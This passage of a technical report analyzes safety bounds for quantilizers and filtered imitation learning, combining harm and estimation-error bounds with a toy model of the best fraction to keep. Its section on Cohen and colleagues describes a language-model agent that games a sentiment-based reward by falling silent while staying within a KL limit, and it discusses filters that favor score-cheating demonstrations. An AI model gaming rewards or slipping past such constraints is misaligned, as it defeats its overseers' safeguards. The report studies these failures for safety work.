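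The rule also treats all demonstrations as interchangeable. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports experiments in which people demonstrated tasks such as pouring water in many places and with many objects. The shortfall in the robot's score shrank roughly as a power of the number of places and objects, with exponents that Sartor and Thompson put at 0.45 to 0.84. The number of demonstrations mattered much less. With 16 places and 64 objects, performance leveled off at about 800 demonstrations out of more than 6,400. A filter that kept an eighth of the demonstrations from every place might therefore barely lower performance. But if the best demonstrators all worked in the same two kitchens, a filter that kept the same number of demonstrations, all from those kitchens, could lower it a lot.

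### When the best demonstrations are easier to learn from

So far we have assumed that the target is equally hard to learn at every p. In practice, filtering changes the target as well as the amount of data, and some of those changes make the target easier to learn.

Kumar and colleagues compare the learned policy with the best possible one, so their bound includes the demonstrators' own mistakes. For tasks in which the total reward of a run is at most 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, behavior cloning on N demonstrated steps loses at most about

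(C − 1)H/2 + SH/N.

S is the number of distinct situations and H is the effective length of the task. C measures how well the data covers optimal behavior. No combination of situation and action is more than C times as common under the optimal policy as in the data. If the demonstrators are already optimal, C = 1 and the first term vanishes, so filtering only reduces N and makes the bound strictly worse. If they aren't optimal, filtering may lower C enough to make up for the smaller N.

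By the formula, keeping a fraction p improves the bound if C falls by more than (2S/N)(1/p − 1). With 100 situations and 10,000 steps, a filter that keeps 10% has to lower C by more than 0.18, and one that keeps 1% has to lower it by more than 1.98. This compares two upper bounds, so it is only a rough guide to actual performance.

Better demonstrations may also need fewer examples. Foster and colleagues' bound for random demonstrators is proportional to σ, and filtering can reduce σ because the kept demonstrations have similar scores. Suppose that luck plays no part, that the score is the reward, and that scores are roughly normal. The standard deviation of scores in the top half is then 0.60 times that of the whole collection. It is 0.41 times as large in the top 10% and 0.31 times in the top 1%. Multiplying by 1/√p gives the change in the ceiling on the main error term. At p = 1% the ceiling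 rises about 3-fold instead of 10-fold, and at p = 50% it falls by 15%. (This calculation is not in their paper, and it leaves out the bound's second term, which still grows about as fast as 1/p.)

In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) tested the effect of consistency by adding random noise to the actions of a scripted demonstrator in two simulated tasks, steering around an obstacle and fitting a square nut onto a peg. With large datasets, the noise did only moderate harm, and small amounts even helped because they led the demonstrator into more varied situations. With small datasets, success fell much further, because a learner with only a few examples could not average out the noise, even though its mean was zero. Consistency therefore matters most when demonstrations are scarce, as they are after a strict filter.

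Belkhale and colleagues also examined human demonstrations from RoboMimic. On the nut task, policies trained on 100 demonstrations from a single group succeeded 36% of the time with the "better" demonstrators, 12% with the "okay" ones and 2% with the "worse" ones. Policies trained on 200 demonstrations by proficient people, a set that overlapped with the "better" one, succeeded 58% of the time. On a second task, moving a can, the success rate was 96% with the 200 proficient demonstrations and 56% with the 100 "better" ones. Quality and quantity both had large effects, but the evidence that consistency explains the effect of quality is weaker. On the nut task, the "worse" group's actions varied no more than the "better" group's by the researchers' measure, although the "worse" group visibly used more varied strategies, such as gripping different parts of the nut. The measure was applied to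 one moment at a time and probably didn't capture this.

Demonstrations can also be too consistent. Skilled demonstrators seldom get into trouble, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery. In the same scripted tasks, random disturbances in the environment often made the learned policy more robust, until the data became too sparse. Yue and colleagues deliberately collected some recordings in which a person took over from a stuck model and steered it back to a normal position. A filter that ranked whole recordings by score might well discard these first.

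Xu and colleagues found that a less successful demonstrator can be better to imitate. One scripted expert inserted the peg cautiously, with two corrective movements at the entrance of the hole, and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm of clearance. Another went straight in and succeeded about half the time. The researchers trained only on each expert's successful attempts and estimated the tightest clearance that a policy could approach with ever more data, which was 2.35 mm for the cautious expert and 1.27 mm for the direct one. They attribute the difference to the cautious expert's corrections, which made it harder to tell from the camera images what to do next. However, the comparison is per successful demonstration, and at 5 mm the direct expert needed about twice as many attempts to produce each one.

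## When estimation error outweighs the safety bound

Imitation error affects safety as well as performance, because the 1/p bound on harm applies to Q_p, and the policy an engineer deploys is only an estimate of Q_p.

As Carey notes, the theorems ignore errors from a finite sample and an imperfect fit. The divergence budget log(1/p) is therefore only a target, and the learned policy's actual divergence from D can be much larger.

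The KL divergence of a policy from D is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a run that D never produces. This often happens with cloned policies, because neural networks usually compute probabilities with a softmax, a formula that never outputs exactly zero. A cloned policy therefore has some chance of taking every available action, including actions that no demonstrator would take.

Training does little to prevent this. The log loss is high when the policy gives a low probability to something the demonstrators did, but it rises only slightly when the policy gives a small probability to things they never do. Suppose that good players never press a certain button in some situation, and the learned policy presses it 1% of the time. If its other probabilities are in the right proportions, the average loss there rises by only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. *RL, but don't do anything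 I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to show that, for an imitator of a trusted person, KL(person‖imitator), which training minimizes, can be arbitrarily small while KL(imitator‖person), which safety depends on, is infinite.

### Adding estimation error to the bound

If a policy can do things that D never does, its expected harm has no limit unless harm itself has one. So let the harm h(x) of a run lie between 0 and some maximum C. Let P be the distribution of runs under the learned policy, and write E_P[h] for the average harm under P, with E_D[h] and E_Q[h] the averages under D and Q_p. (The bounds below combine published results, but the combination is made here.)

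The total variation distance between P and Q_p is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Replacing Q_p with P can raise the average harm by at most C times this distance. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) lists the standard fact that total variation never exceeds the Hellinger distance, the square root of D_H². Put L = log(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is again the number of candidate policies and δ the chance of a misleading sample. The bound of Foster and colleagues then limits the Hellinger distance to √(2L/(pn)), so with probability at least 1 − δ,

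E_P[h] ≤ E_D[h]/p + C√(2L/(pn)).

The first term is the safety bound and the second is the estimation error. This simple form is wasteful when harm is rare under Q_p, because the square root makes a small distance look large. A sharper form comes from the inequality

E_P[h] ≤ 3E_Q[h] + 2C·D_H²(P, Q_p).

To prove it, write Q for Q_p and factor P − Q as (√P − √Q)(√P + √Q). Multiplying by h, summing over all runs and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

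E_P[h] − E_Q[h] ≤ √( Σ h(√P − √Q)² ) · √( Σ h(√P + √Q)² ).

The first sum is at most C·D_H², since h never exceeds C. The second is at most 2(E_P[h] + E_Q[h]), since (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². A geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean, so the product of the two roots is at most

C·D_H² + (E_P[h] + E_Q[h])/2.

Moving the E_P[h] terms to one side and doubling gives the inequality. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* proves a version with 4C in place of 2C. Substituting the 1/p bound and the Hellinger bound yields the sharper form,

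E_P[h] ≤ 3E_D[h]/p + 4CL/(pn).

Both terms are proportional to 1/p, so p has no effect on which is larger. For a failure that either happens or doesn't, C is 1 and E_D[h] is the demonstrators' failure rate f. The estimation term is then the larger one whenever

f < 4L/(3n),

at every p. This is surprising, because one would expect scarce data to matter most after a strict filter. Scarcity does get worse as p falls, but the safety bound weakens at the same rate. If estimation error is the larger term after a 1% filter, it was already the larger term when the engineer imitated everyone. For harm, then, there is no kept fraction at which scarcity takes over from the safety bound, and the comparison depends on how many demonstrations there are and how rarely the demonstrators fail.

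In the simple form, the safety term grows as 1/p and the estimation term only as 1/√p, so estimation error is larger when p exceeds f²n/(2L), and the safety term is larger when the filter is stricter than that. With 100,000 demonstrations, L = 10 and a failure rate of 0.1%, the two terms are equal at p = 0.5%. Each is then 0.2, which is too high to be of much use.

### One catastrophe in a million runs

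Suppose an engineer has 100,000 demonstrations of a task in which people cause a catastrophe once in a million runs. Let L = 10 and C = 1, so expected harm equals the probability of a catastrophe.

| Fraction kept (p) | Kept set (pn) | Safety bound, f/p | Estimation term, sharper form | Estimation term, simple form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0004 | 0.014 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.004 | 0.045 |
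| 1% | 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

After a 1% filter, the safety bound limits Q_p to one catastrophe in 10,000 runs. For the learned policy, the sharper form guarantees a limit of only about one in 25, and the simple form one in seven. The estimation term in the sharper form is 400 times the safety bound in every row, and the two would be equal only with about 13 million demonstrations. Even without a filter, the guaranteed limit for a policy that imitates everyone is hundreds of times the demonstrators' own catastrophe rate.

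The constants are somewhat generous, and the triangle inequality gives a tighter bound (also derived here). Think of the values √(h(x)P(x)) for all runs x as the coordinates of one point, and √(h(x)Q(x)) as those of another. The points lie √E_P[h] and √E_Q[h] from the origin and at most √C·D_H from each other, so

√E_P[h] ≤ √E_Q[h] + √C·D_H.

Squaring this and substituting as before gives

E_P[h] ≤ (1/p)·( √E_D[h] + √(2CL/n) )².

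At p = 1%, this lowers the safety bound from one in 25 to about one in 44. Finite data has the same effect on the bound as a higher rate of catastrophe among the demonstrators, in this case about 230 in a million instead of one in a million. The filter then multiplies that rate by 1/p.

However, L = 10 is very optimistic, because with δ = 5% it allows a choice among only about 1,100 policies. The small game described earlier, with 100 situations and four actions in each, has L of about 142, which raises the estimation term at p = 1% from 0.04 to 0.57. For a network with a million 16-bit parameters, L is about 11 million if we count every possible setting, and the bound guarantees nothing unless the kept set contains more than 44 million demonstrations.

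Neural networks learn from far less data than such counts imply, so an engineer might prefer to measure the error. KL(Q_p‖P) is the average log loss on fresh demonstrations, summed over each whole demonstration, minus the lowest average loss any policy could achieve. D_H² is never larger than this. But small errors add up over a long task. An excess loss of 0.001 nats at each of 1,250 steps comes to 1.25 nats, which is too much for the sharper form to rule anything out. Reducing the estimation term to 0.0001 would require an average excess of at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats per step, and the engineer would have to know the lowest achievable loss to that precision.

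A better learning algorithm wouldn't remove the problem in the worst case. Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound that also falls only as one over the number of demonstrations, even when the learner has just two policies to choose from. The earlier example of a rare situation with two possible actions shows how this can affect safety. Suppose the situation arises once in 1,000 runs, one action is catastrophic, and every demonstrator avoids it, so it adds no harm under D or Q_p. A learner that has 1,000 kept demonstrations, and guesses if none of them covers the situation, still causes a catastrophe at an average rate of about 0.00018. This already exceeds the safety bound of 0.0001 in the table, and a real task may have many such situations.

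### What inspection and testing can establish

The one-in-a-million rate was an assumption, and demonstrations alone rarely justify such an assumption. If a fraction r of runs is harmful, the probability that m independent demonstrations include no harmful run is (1 − r)^m, or about e^(−rm). This falls to 5% when rm is about 3. So an engineer who finds no harmful runs among m kept demonstrations can conclude, at 95% confidence, only that the harmful rate under Q_p is below about 3/m. With 1,000 kept demonstrations, this limit is 0.3%, thirty times the safety bound in the example.

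Inspecting the discarded demonstrations too doesn't improve this figure. Finding nothing harmful in all 100,000 shows that the rate under D is below 0.003%, but dividing by p = 1% brings the limit for Q_p back to 0.3%. The two calculations always agree when the inspection finds nothing, since (3/n)/p = 3/(pn). The 1/p bound therefore helps only when there is other evidence of the demonstrators' safety, such as accident statistics that cover far more runs than anyone has recorded in detail.

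Without such outside knowledge, the first term of the sharper form becomes 9/(pn). With L = 10, the total is 49/(pn), or 4.9% for a kept set of 1,000. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a million this way would require keeping and inspecting 49 million demonstrations.

Testing the learned policy directly is more efficient. If m trial runs produce no catastrophe, the same 3/m limit applies, and it covers harm from the demonstrators, from scarce data and from a network that cannot represent Q_p. About three million clean runs would establish a rate below one in a million, which may be practical in a simulator but probably not with a physical robot. Clean runs are weak evidence, however, unless the test conditions match those of actual use and the testers can recognize harm, which includes telling a clever technique from an abuse of the scoring system.

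### How likely are the mistakes to be catastrophic?

All of these bounds describe worst cases. When the estimation term is large, the theory can't rule out frequent catastrophes, but it doesn't predict them either. The sharper form has to allow for every error being as harmful as possible, though most errors in most tasks are less harmful than that.

The learned policy may produce some runs that Q_p never does. Each adds its full probability under P to the squared Hellinger distance, so together they make up at most 2L/(pn) of the policy's runs, or 2% in the example at p = 1%. If fewer than one in 200 of these novel runs is catastrophic, they add less than the 0.0001 that the safety bound already allows. That fraction depends on the task. A typical slip in pinball only loses the ball, but one wrong turn of the wheel on a mountain road may be catastrophic.

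Cloning errors also differ from the harm that filtering can amplify, because the score doesn't select for them. A filter keeps demonstrations that score well, so if cheating raises the score, it systematically keeps demonstrations that cheat. A learner that misjudges a rare situation is as likely to do something useless as something that raises the score. If a catastrophe requires a sequence of many deliberate steps, random errors will seldom produce one, and estimation error probably matters much less than the bound suggests. The bound is a better guide for tasks where one unlucky action can do serious damage.

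In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) considers building a quantilizer by training a model on human text, prompting it to write as a good and capable person doing some task, sampling several answers and returning the best. He concludes that any gain in power over the underlying model brings a matching gain in danger. One commenter replies that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems that don't imitate people at all, and expects the purely statistical tradeoff between filtering and safety to be "pretty unimportant". The commenter worries more that the training distribution itself may not be safe.

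The combined bound helps show when the commenter is right. With n = 100,000 and L = 10, the safety term exceeds the estimation term whenever the demonstrators' failure rate is above about 0.013%. If 1% of the demonstrations are harmful, the safety term is 75 times the estimation term, and collecting more of the same data hardly improves the bound. Unsafe data may well be the main problem with text from the internet. Jermyn worries, for example, that a model might play a deceptive AI posing as a good human biologist. But the statistical tradeoff remains when the data is unsafe, because a filter can still multiply the 1% harmful share by up to 1/p. For records of careful professionals who almost never cause a disaster, scarce data weakens the guarantee more than unsafe data does.

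Prompts can make the effective p very small. RyanCarey (2021) suggests in *RyanCarey's Shortform* treating a language model such as GPT-3 as a quantilizer whose p is the probability that a person would have written the prompt. For a long or unusual prompt, that probability is tiny, so the guarantee is very weak.

Another comment on Jermyn's post says the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm of an action has no upper limit. This is too strict for Q_p itself, since the 1/p bound needs only a finite average harm under D, but it is correct for a learned policy, where the maximum harm C multiplies the whole estimation term. Someone replying to the comment doubts that useful limits on the harm exist.

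Jermyn's scheme also trains on everything first and filters the model's output afterward, which reverses the usual order but doesn't avoid estimation error. A model trained on all n demonstrations has expected harm of at most 3E_D[h] + 4CL/n, and selecting the top fraction p of its output can multiply that by 1/p. This gives the same sharper bound as before, for an equally large set of candidate policies. In practice, this order may be riskier in one respect, because the selection now acts on the model's own mistakes and favors any that happen to score well.

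### An optimizer can seek out the mistakes

Cohen and colleagues study the extreme case, in which a reinforcement learner maximizes a reward while staying within a fixed KL divergence of a learned imitator. Developers commonly fine-tune language models in roughly this way, with the original model as the imitator. They hope that keeping the learner close to a model of human behavior also keeps it close to human behavior.

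Their main theorem shows why this can fail, even for an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that fits the data, a second might make the same predictions in every situation so far, but add that the demonstrator will start maximizing the reward after some event that has never happened. No existing data can distinguish the two. If the extra instructions take Δ bits of code, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. The imitator therefore still treats reward-maximizing behavior as a real possibility after the event, even if no human would ever act that way. An optimizer can wait for the event and then switch to that behavior, which adds only about Δ bits of divergence in total, however long the behavior continues.

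More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet. The theorem offers little reassurance, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

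The same researchers tested a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. A second model scored the student's replies for positive sentiment, and that score was the agent's reward. The researchers limited the agent's total divergence from the unmodified model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation, depending on the run.

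When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the sentiment model scored an empty reply as a neutral 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the reference model also assigned further silence a high probability. When allowed 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. A language model asked to compare transcripts chose the original teacher over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

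A filter that keeps one demonstration in 22,000 has a divergence budget of 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that the teacher repeatedly responded to such replies with silence in even one in 22,000 of the original conversations. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the imitator but more than 10 nats from the people the imitator learned from.

The result doesn't transfer directly to behavior cloning on filtered data. A cloned policy samples from its own probabilities and doesn't search for the most rewarding mistake, and the paper notes that such simple behaviors seldom appear in direct samples from an imitator. The experiment also didn't confirm every step of the theory, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. But the finding is relevant if an engineer uses the cloned policy as the starting point for reinforcement learning, because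 the learner may then search for the errors that rarely appeared under behavior cloning.

### Ways to restore the guarantee

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, based on earlier work by Cohen. It keeps every model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the plausible models include the true demonstrator, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be to take it.

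Applying this to the kept set, an extension made in this report, would remove the estimation term. Runs that the system completes without help would be no more probable than under Q_p, so they would be at most 1/p times as probable as under D. Their contribution to expected harm would be at most E_D[h]/p, without assuming a maximum harm C. Scarce data would instead make plausible models disagree more, so the system would ask for help more often. Cohen's earlier work proves that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over time. That still allows the probability to fall as slowly as 1/√t, which would mean about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps.

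Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator at a useful scale. Training several networks and taking the lowest of their probabilities might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, because the networks might all miss the same plausible explanation.

When the demonstrator is a language model, the engineer can look up the probability it assigned to each action. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) uses these probabilities to prove bounds on KL(learned policy‖demonstrator), the direction that matters for safety, with an estimation error that falls as one over the number of demonstrations. The proof assumes, among other things, that no candidate policy makes any run more than a fixed number of times as likely as the demonstrator does. This assumption is already a safety bound of the 1/p kind, so the method depends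 on having ruled out the worst cases in advance.

An engineer could also enforce the limit directly by discarding any answer x for which P(x) is larger than D(x)/p, where P is the learned policy and D is the model that wrote the demonstrations. By our calculation, if a share a of answers passes this check, no answer that reaches the user is more than 1/(ap) times as likely as under D. With p = 1% and half the answers passing, expected harm is at most 200 times that of the original model, however few demonstrations the policy was trained on. The check can't be used with human demonstrators, because they can't supply the probabilities D(x).

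## Which fraction gives the best performance

The engineer still wants the best-performing policy within whatever limit on harm the designer accepts. A toy model shows where the gain from imitating better demonstrations balances the loss from having less data. The model is only an illustration, because its numbers were calculated for this report and its constants don't come from experiments.

Assume that scores are normal and, for now, that they measure true quality exactly. The kept demonstrations then average φ(z_p)/p standard deviations above the whole collection. Assume also that imitation error costs √(d/(pn)) standard deviations, which is the square-root rate that theory predicts for demonstrators who make random choices. The number d measures how hard the policy is to learn. With exactly d kept demonstrations, the learned policy falls one standard deviation short of Q_p. So

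net performance = φ(z_p)/p − √(d/(pn)),

where zero is the level of the average demonstrator.

To find the best p, consider what happens when the filter loosens slightly. The demonstrations it newly admits all score about z_p, the cutoff, so they pull down the average of the kept set at a rate of (φ(z_p)/p − z_p)/p. The imitation loss falls at a rate of ½√(d/(pn))/p. At the optimum these rates are equal, which gives

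φ(z_p)/p − z_p = ½√(d/(pn)).

The left side is the gap between the average kept demonstration and the worst one kept. The filter is too loose if this gap is more than half the imitation loss, and too strict if it is less.

The table shows net performance for d = 100.

| Fraction kept (p) | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.32 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
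| 10% | 0.75 | 1.44 | 1.65 |
| 1% | −0.50 | 1.67 | 2.35 |
| 0.1% | −6.63 | 0.20 | 2.37 |
| **Best fraction** | 11% | 1.9% | 0.28% |
| **Performance there** | 0.76 | 1.71 | 2.47 |
| **Demonstrations kept there** | about 110 | about 190 | about 280 |

Keeping the best 1% of 1,000 demonstrations leaves ten, and the resulting policy is worse than one that imitates all 1,000. With 100,000 demonstrations, the same fraction leaves 1,000 and is close to the best choice.

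When the amount of data grows a hundredfold, the best filter becomes about 39 times stricter, while the kept set grows only 2.6-fold. This follows from the optimum condition, which sets the size of the best kept set at d/4 divided by the square of the gap, because the gap shrinks very slowly as p falls. The best kept set holds approximately (d/2)·log(1/p) demonstrations, or 50 for each nat of divergence budget when d = 100. This approximation is within about 6% of the exact answer in all three columns.

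An engineer doesn't need to know d precisely, because performance changes little near the optimum. With 1,000 demonstrations, any fraction between 5% and 20% gives performance within about 0.11 standard deviations of the optimum.

The best fraction depends more on how quickly imitation loss is assumed to fall as demonstrations are added. If it fell as a power law with exponent 0.23, like some of the measured errors for video games and robots, the best fraction of 1,000 demonstrations would be about 1.5%, or 15 demonstrations. Nobody measured those exponents on a set that small, and a power law is probably not very meaningful there.

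### When the score is partly luck

Now let the score be an imperfect measure, with correlation ρ to true quality. If both are normal, selection improves true quality by only ρ·φ(z_p)/p standard deviations, while the loss from scarce data stays the same. The optimum condition becomes

ρ( φ(z_p)/p − z_p ) = ½√(d/(pn)).

Dividing by ρ shows that a noisy score has the same effect on the best fraction as a harder task, with d/ρ² in place of d. At ρ = 0.5, the task is in effect four times as hard. With 1,000 demonstrations, the best fraction rises from 11% to 27%, and net performance is almost exactly zero because the gain from selection only offsets the imitation error. With 100,000 demonstrations, the best fraction rises from 0.28% to 0.9%, and net performance falls from 2.47 to about 1.0.

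When the correlation between score and true quality is 0.5, luck accounts for three-quarters of the variance in scores. Filtering by score selects for both luck and quality, but mostly for whichever varies more. The top 1% of demonstrations score 5.3 standard deviations of true quality above average, but 4.0 of that is luck, so the learned policy can copy only the remaining 1.3.

With normal noise, stricter selection still improves the target, but slowly. When a bad gamble sometimes pays well, stricter selection can make the target worse, as in the earlier example of choosing between a safe option and a gamble.

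Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, propose judging a run by the average return of similar runs. A neural network sorts the runs into groups, and its training discourages groups that reveal how the chance events turned out. The policy then learns to imitate behavior with a given average return. They compared it, on games with random elements, with a policy that imitates whatever preceded a given individual return. The best performance rose from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048 and from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four, where 1 is the maximum. These policies condition on a return instead of discarding data, but a filter could rank demonstrations by the same group averages.

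*Skill or Luck?* (2024) addresses the problem by splitting each return into a part that the agent's actions caused and a part outside its control. A lottery winner's prize, for example, would fall entirely in the second part, because any other numbers had the same expected payoff.

Where each player has recorded several games, simple averaging may be enough. If one game's score has a correlation of 0.5 with the player's skill, the average of ten games has a correlation of 0.88, provided that luck is independent from game to game. In the toy model, that brings the best fraction of 1,000 demonstrations down from 27% to 13% and raises net performance from zero to 0.55. (This is somewhat optimistic, because the kept games then come from fewer people.)

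A score can also be unrelated to quality. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment that ranked 62,562 worked examples of reasoning by how well structured they were and fine-tuned a model on the top 15,607. The model scored 69.5, the same as when trained on all the examples. Training on 15,607 random examples gave 69.0, a difference well within the noise. The researchers had predicted that selection would win by more than two points. Without the random control, they might have credited the ranking for matching the full dataset with a quarter of the examples, when a random quarter did about as well.

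### The safety floor

Nothing in the toy model so far limits harm. If τ is the highest expected harm per run that the designer will accept, the safety bound keeps Q_p within it provided that

p ≥ E_D[harm]/τ.

If demonstrators fail in one run in 1,000 and a designer accepts one failure in 100, the floor on p is 10%. With 1,000 demonstrations, the floor makes no difference, because data is so scarce that the best fraction is already 11%. With 100,000, the best fraction for performance is 0.28%, but the bound would then allow Q_p to fail in 36% of runs. The floor raises p to 10%, which reduces performance from 2.47 to 1.65.

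Substituting the floor into the optimum condition and solving for n gives the collection size at which the floor replaces data scarcity as the limiting factor. The table again uses d = 100 and an accurate score, and assumes the designer accepts a 1% failure rate.

| Demonstrators' failure rate | Safety floor | Floor takes over above | Performance at the floor with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
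| 0.5% | 50% | 79 demonstrations | 0.80 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1,100 | 1.75 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 22,000 | 2.67 |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 330,000 | 3.37 |

Once the floor limits the fraction kept, finding more careful demonstrators improves performance more than recording more demonstrations from the same people. At a floor of 10%, going from 100,000 demonstrations to an unlimited number adds only 0.1 standard deviations. Recruiting demonstrators who fail a tenth as often adds 0.7, because it lets the engineer keep the best 1% instead of the best 10%.

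This floor applies to Q_p. A guarantee for the learned policy has to allow for estimation error as well, and the tightest of the combined bounds derived earlier turns the condition into

p ≥ ( √E_D[harm] + √(2CL/n) )²/τ.

With C = 1 and the optimistic value L = 10, the floor in the example rises from 10% to 21% for 100,000 demonstrations. For 1,000 demonstrations, it is about 300%, so neither filtering nor imitating everyone meets it. The designer would have to rely on tests of the finished policy.

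### Published theories of selection

*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* is the closest published counterpart to the toy model. The method trains a network to predict the future reward that follows each action, then clones only the recorded actions whose predicted value is in the top fraction p of what the demonstrators would do in the same situation. The paper proves a lower bound on how much the learned policy improves on the demonstrators. The bound rises with the predicted value of the kept actions, which a stricter filter increases, and falls with prediction error and imitation error.

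If both kinds of error shrink as the square root of the sample size, the penalty grows as p^(−3/2), compared with p^(−1/2) in the toy model. Using p^(−3/2) in the toy model moves the best fraction to nearly two-thirds for 1,000 demonstrations and about a fifth for 100,000. The researchers think their bound is often much too pessimistic about the loss from the policy reaching situations that are rare in the data, so the steeper rate is better treated as a cautious limit than as a forecast.

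They also ran a small experiment. Each situation was a number s between 0 and 1, the ideal action was 1 − s, and the demonstrators picked actions at random from a range that depended on s. Across 50 repetitions at each setting, stricter filters gave policies with less bias but more variation between repetitions. The best filter depended on the size of the dataset, as in the toy model.

On a benchmark of simulated robots, filtering actions often beat filtering whole runs. For a hopping robot with data of mixed quality, filtering actions scored 94.6, filtering whole runs scored 77.0, and cloning everything scored 23.2. For a walking robot with similar data, filtering whole runs scored higher, 61.8 to 55.0. As noted earlier, filtering single actions lets permitted harm compound, which these scores don't measure.

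Other theories concern classification, where the learner has to label examples correctly. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, analyzed a simple linear classifier whose training labels are all correct, and ranked the examples by difficulty. They found that it is better to keep the easy examples when data is scarce and the hard ones when it is plentiful. Easy examples convey the rough shape of the rule, and hard ones refine it. The best fraction to keep also falls as the pool grows, so their theory agrees with the toy model on this point even though it has no bad demonstrations to remove. (Scaling studies of pretraining data, covered later, measure such optima directly.)

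Their results are less encouraging when the ranking is imperfect. In their theory, a second classifier ranks the examples, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its decision boundary and the true one. At 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further improvement, and at 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Normal noise in the toy model never creates such a limit, but it does mean that a strict filter needs more data to be worthwhile. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that ranking examples by a score is generally unsuitable for keeping 30% or less.

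A stricter filter can work when the model has already learned related tasks. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned an image model, pretrained on a large dataset, on 10% of a smaller dataset, and it did at least as well as when fine-tuned on the whole smaller dataset. In the toy model, pretraining would lower d. The best fraction depends only on d/n, so cutting d from 100 to 10 changes the best fraction as much as collecting ten times as many demonstrations.

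*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) also considers the possibility that training labels are wrong. It tests a filter that keeps the hard examples on small and large datasets, labeled by either a strong or a weak source. Strict filtering worked best when the dataset was large and the source was strong. Keeping all the data was best in the other three combinations.

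Data from weak demonstrators may still be worth filtering. The comparison selects examples by difficulty, which is a poor way to remove bad labels. The paper proves that, for a weak source and an excellent filter, keeping the easy examples is the best difficulty-based rule at any given fraction. A score that identifies good demonstrations selects by quality instead, and the toy model suggests that it helps most when the demonstrators vary widely in skill.

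Dohmatob and colleagues apply their theory to published results on competition mathematics. A language model fine-tuned on 1,000 solutions, chosen from a pool of 59,000, solved 56.7% of the problems in one contest, compared with 53.3% when fine-tuned on the whole pool. On the hardest problems in such contests, more data gave better results. In a separate study, the score rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. They argue that the model could already solve most ordinary problems and needed only refinement, but had to learn the hard ones from the data. In the toy model, this would correspond to a smaller d for ordinary problems. However, the second comparison mixes datasets from different sources, so differences in their quality may also have contributed.

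Even without bad labels, training on a subset can give lower error than training on the full dataset. Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, used a rough preliminary model to choose which images to label. Well-chosen subsets as small as 40% of the data gave error close to that of the full sample, and sometimes lower. Kolossov and colleagues also found that the best selection rule depends on the fraction kept. A common heuristic favors examples for which the preliminary model's predictions are uncertain, but keeping only the most uncertain ones sometimes failed badly. So an engineer who lowers p may need to change the ranking as well as the cutoff.

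### Finding the best fraction in practice

A good subset may exist without anyone being able to find it. Hanneke, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for ERMs*, study how well a fixed learning rule can do when someone picks its training examples from a larger population, and prove optimal bounds for several basic problems, including linear classification. Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, ask whether a selection method could identify such a subset from the data. For any fraction below one-third, they construct problems in which an accurate subset exists, yet every combination of selection method and learner has an expected error of at least a constant times

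n/(n + v),

where n is the number of training examples and v is the number of extra examples available for checking. The error doesn't vanish unless v is much larger than n.

In their construction there are about as many rare subgroups as training examples, and only some come up in use. The data is seldom enough to determine which ones, so the method can't reliably identify examples that are safe to discard. This is a worst case, but something like it could arise for the pinball players. The awkward ball positions that a policy will meet depend on how it plays, which the engineer doesn't know when choosing the games.

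Choosing p is much easier than choosing individual demonstrations if the score tracks quality. The engineer can train policies at four or five values of p and compare them. If test runs vary about as much as the demonstrations do, about 800 runs of each policy are enough for a difference of 0.1 standard deviations to equal two standard errors.

*Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a sweep of this kind for a simulated robot that picks up objects. A filter dropped the recorded samples least like the others, and the rest trained a model to repair noisy samples. As the fraction it kept fell from 90% to 50%, the robot's success rate rose from 54% to 91%. The success rate dropped sharply when the filter kept less than 50%. The best fraction was in the middle, as the toy model predicts, although the discarded samples weren't entirely lost because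 the system could repair them.

### What the discarded demonstrations could have taught

The toy model's most serious flaw is that it assumes discarded demonstrations have no value. Even a poor player knows the controls, and even a clumsy robot operator shows the arm how to approach a cup. A beginner's recording may teach these shared skills nearly as well as an expert's.

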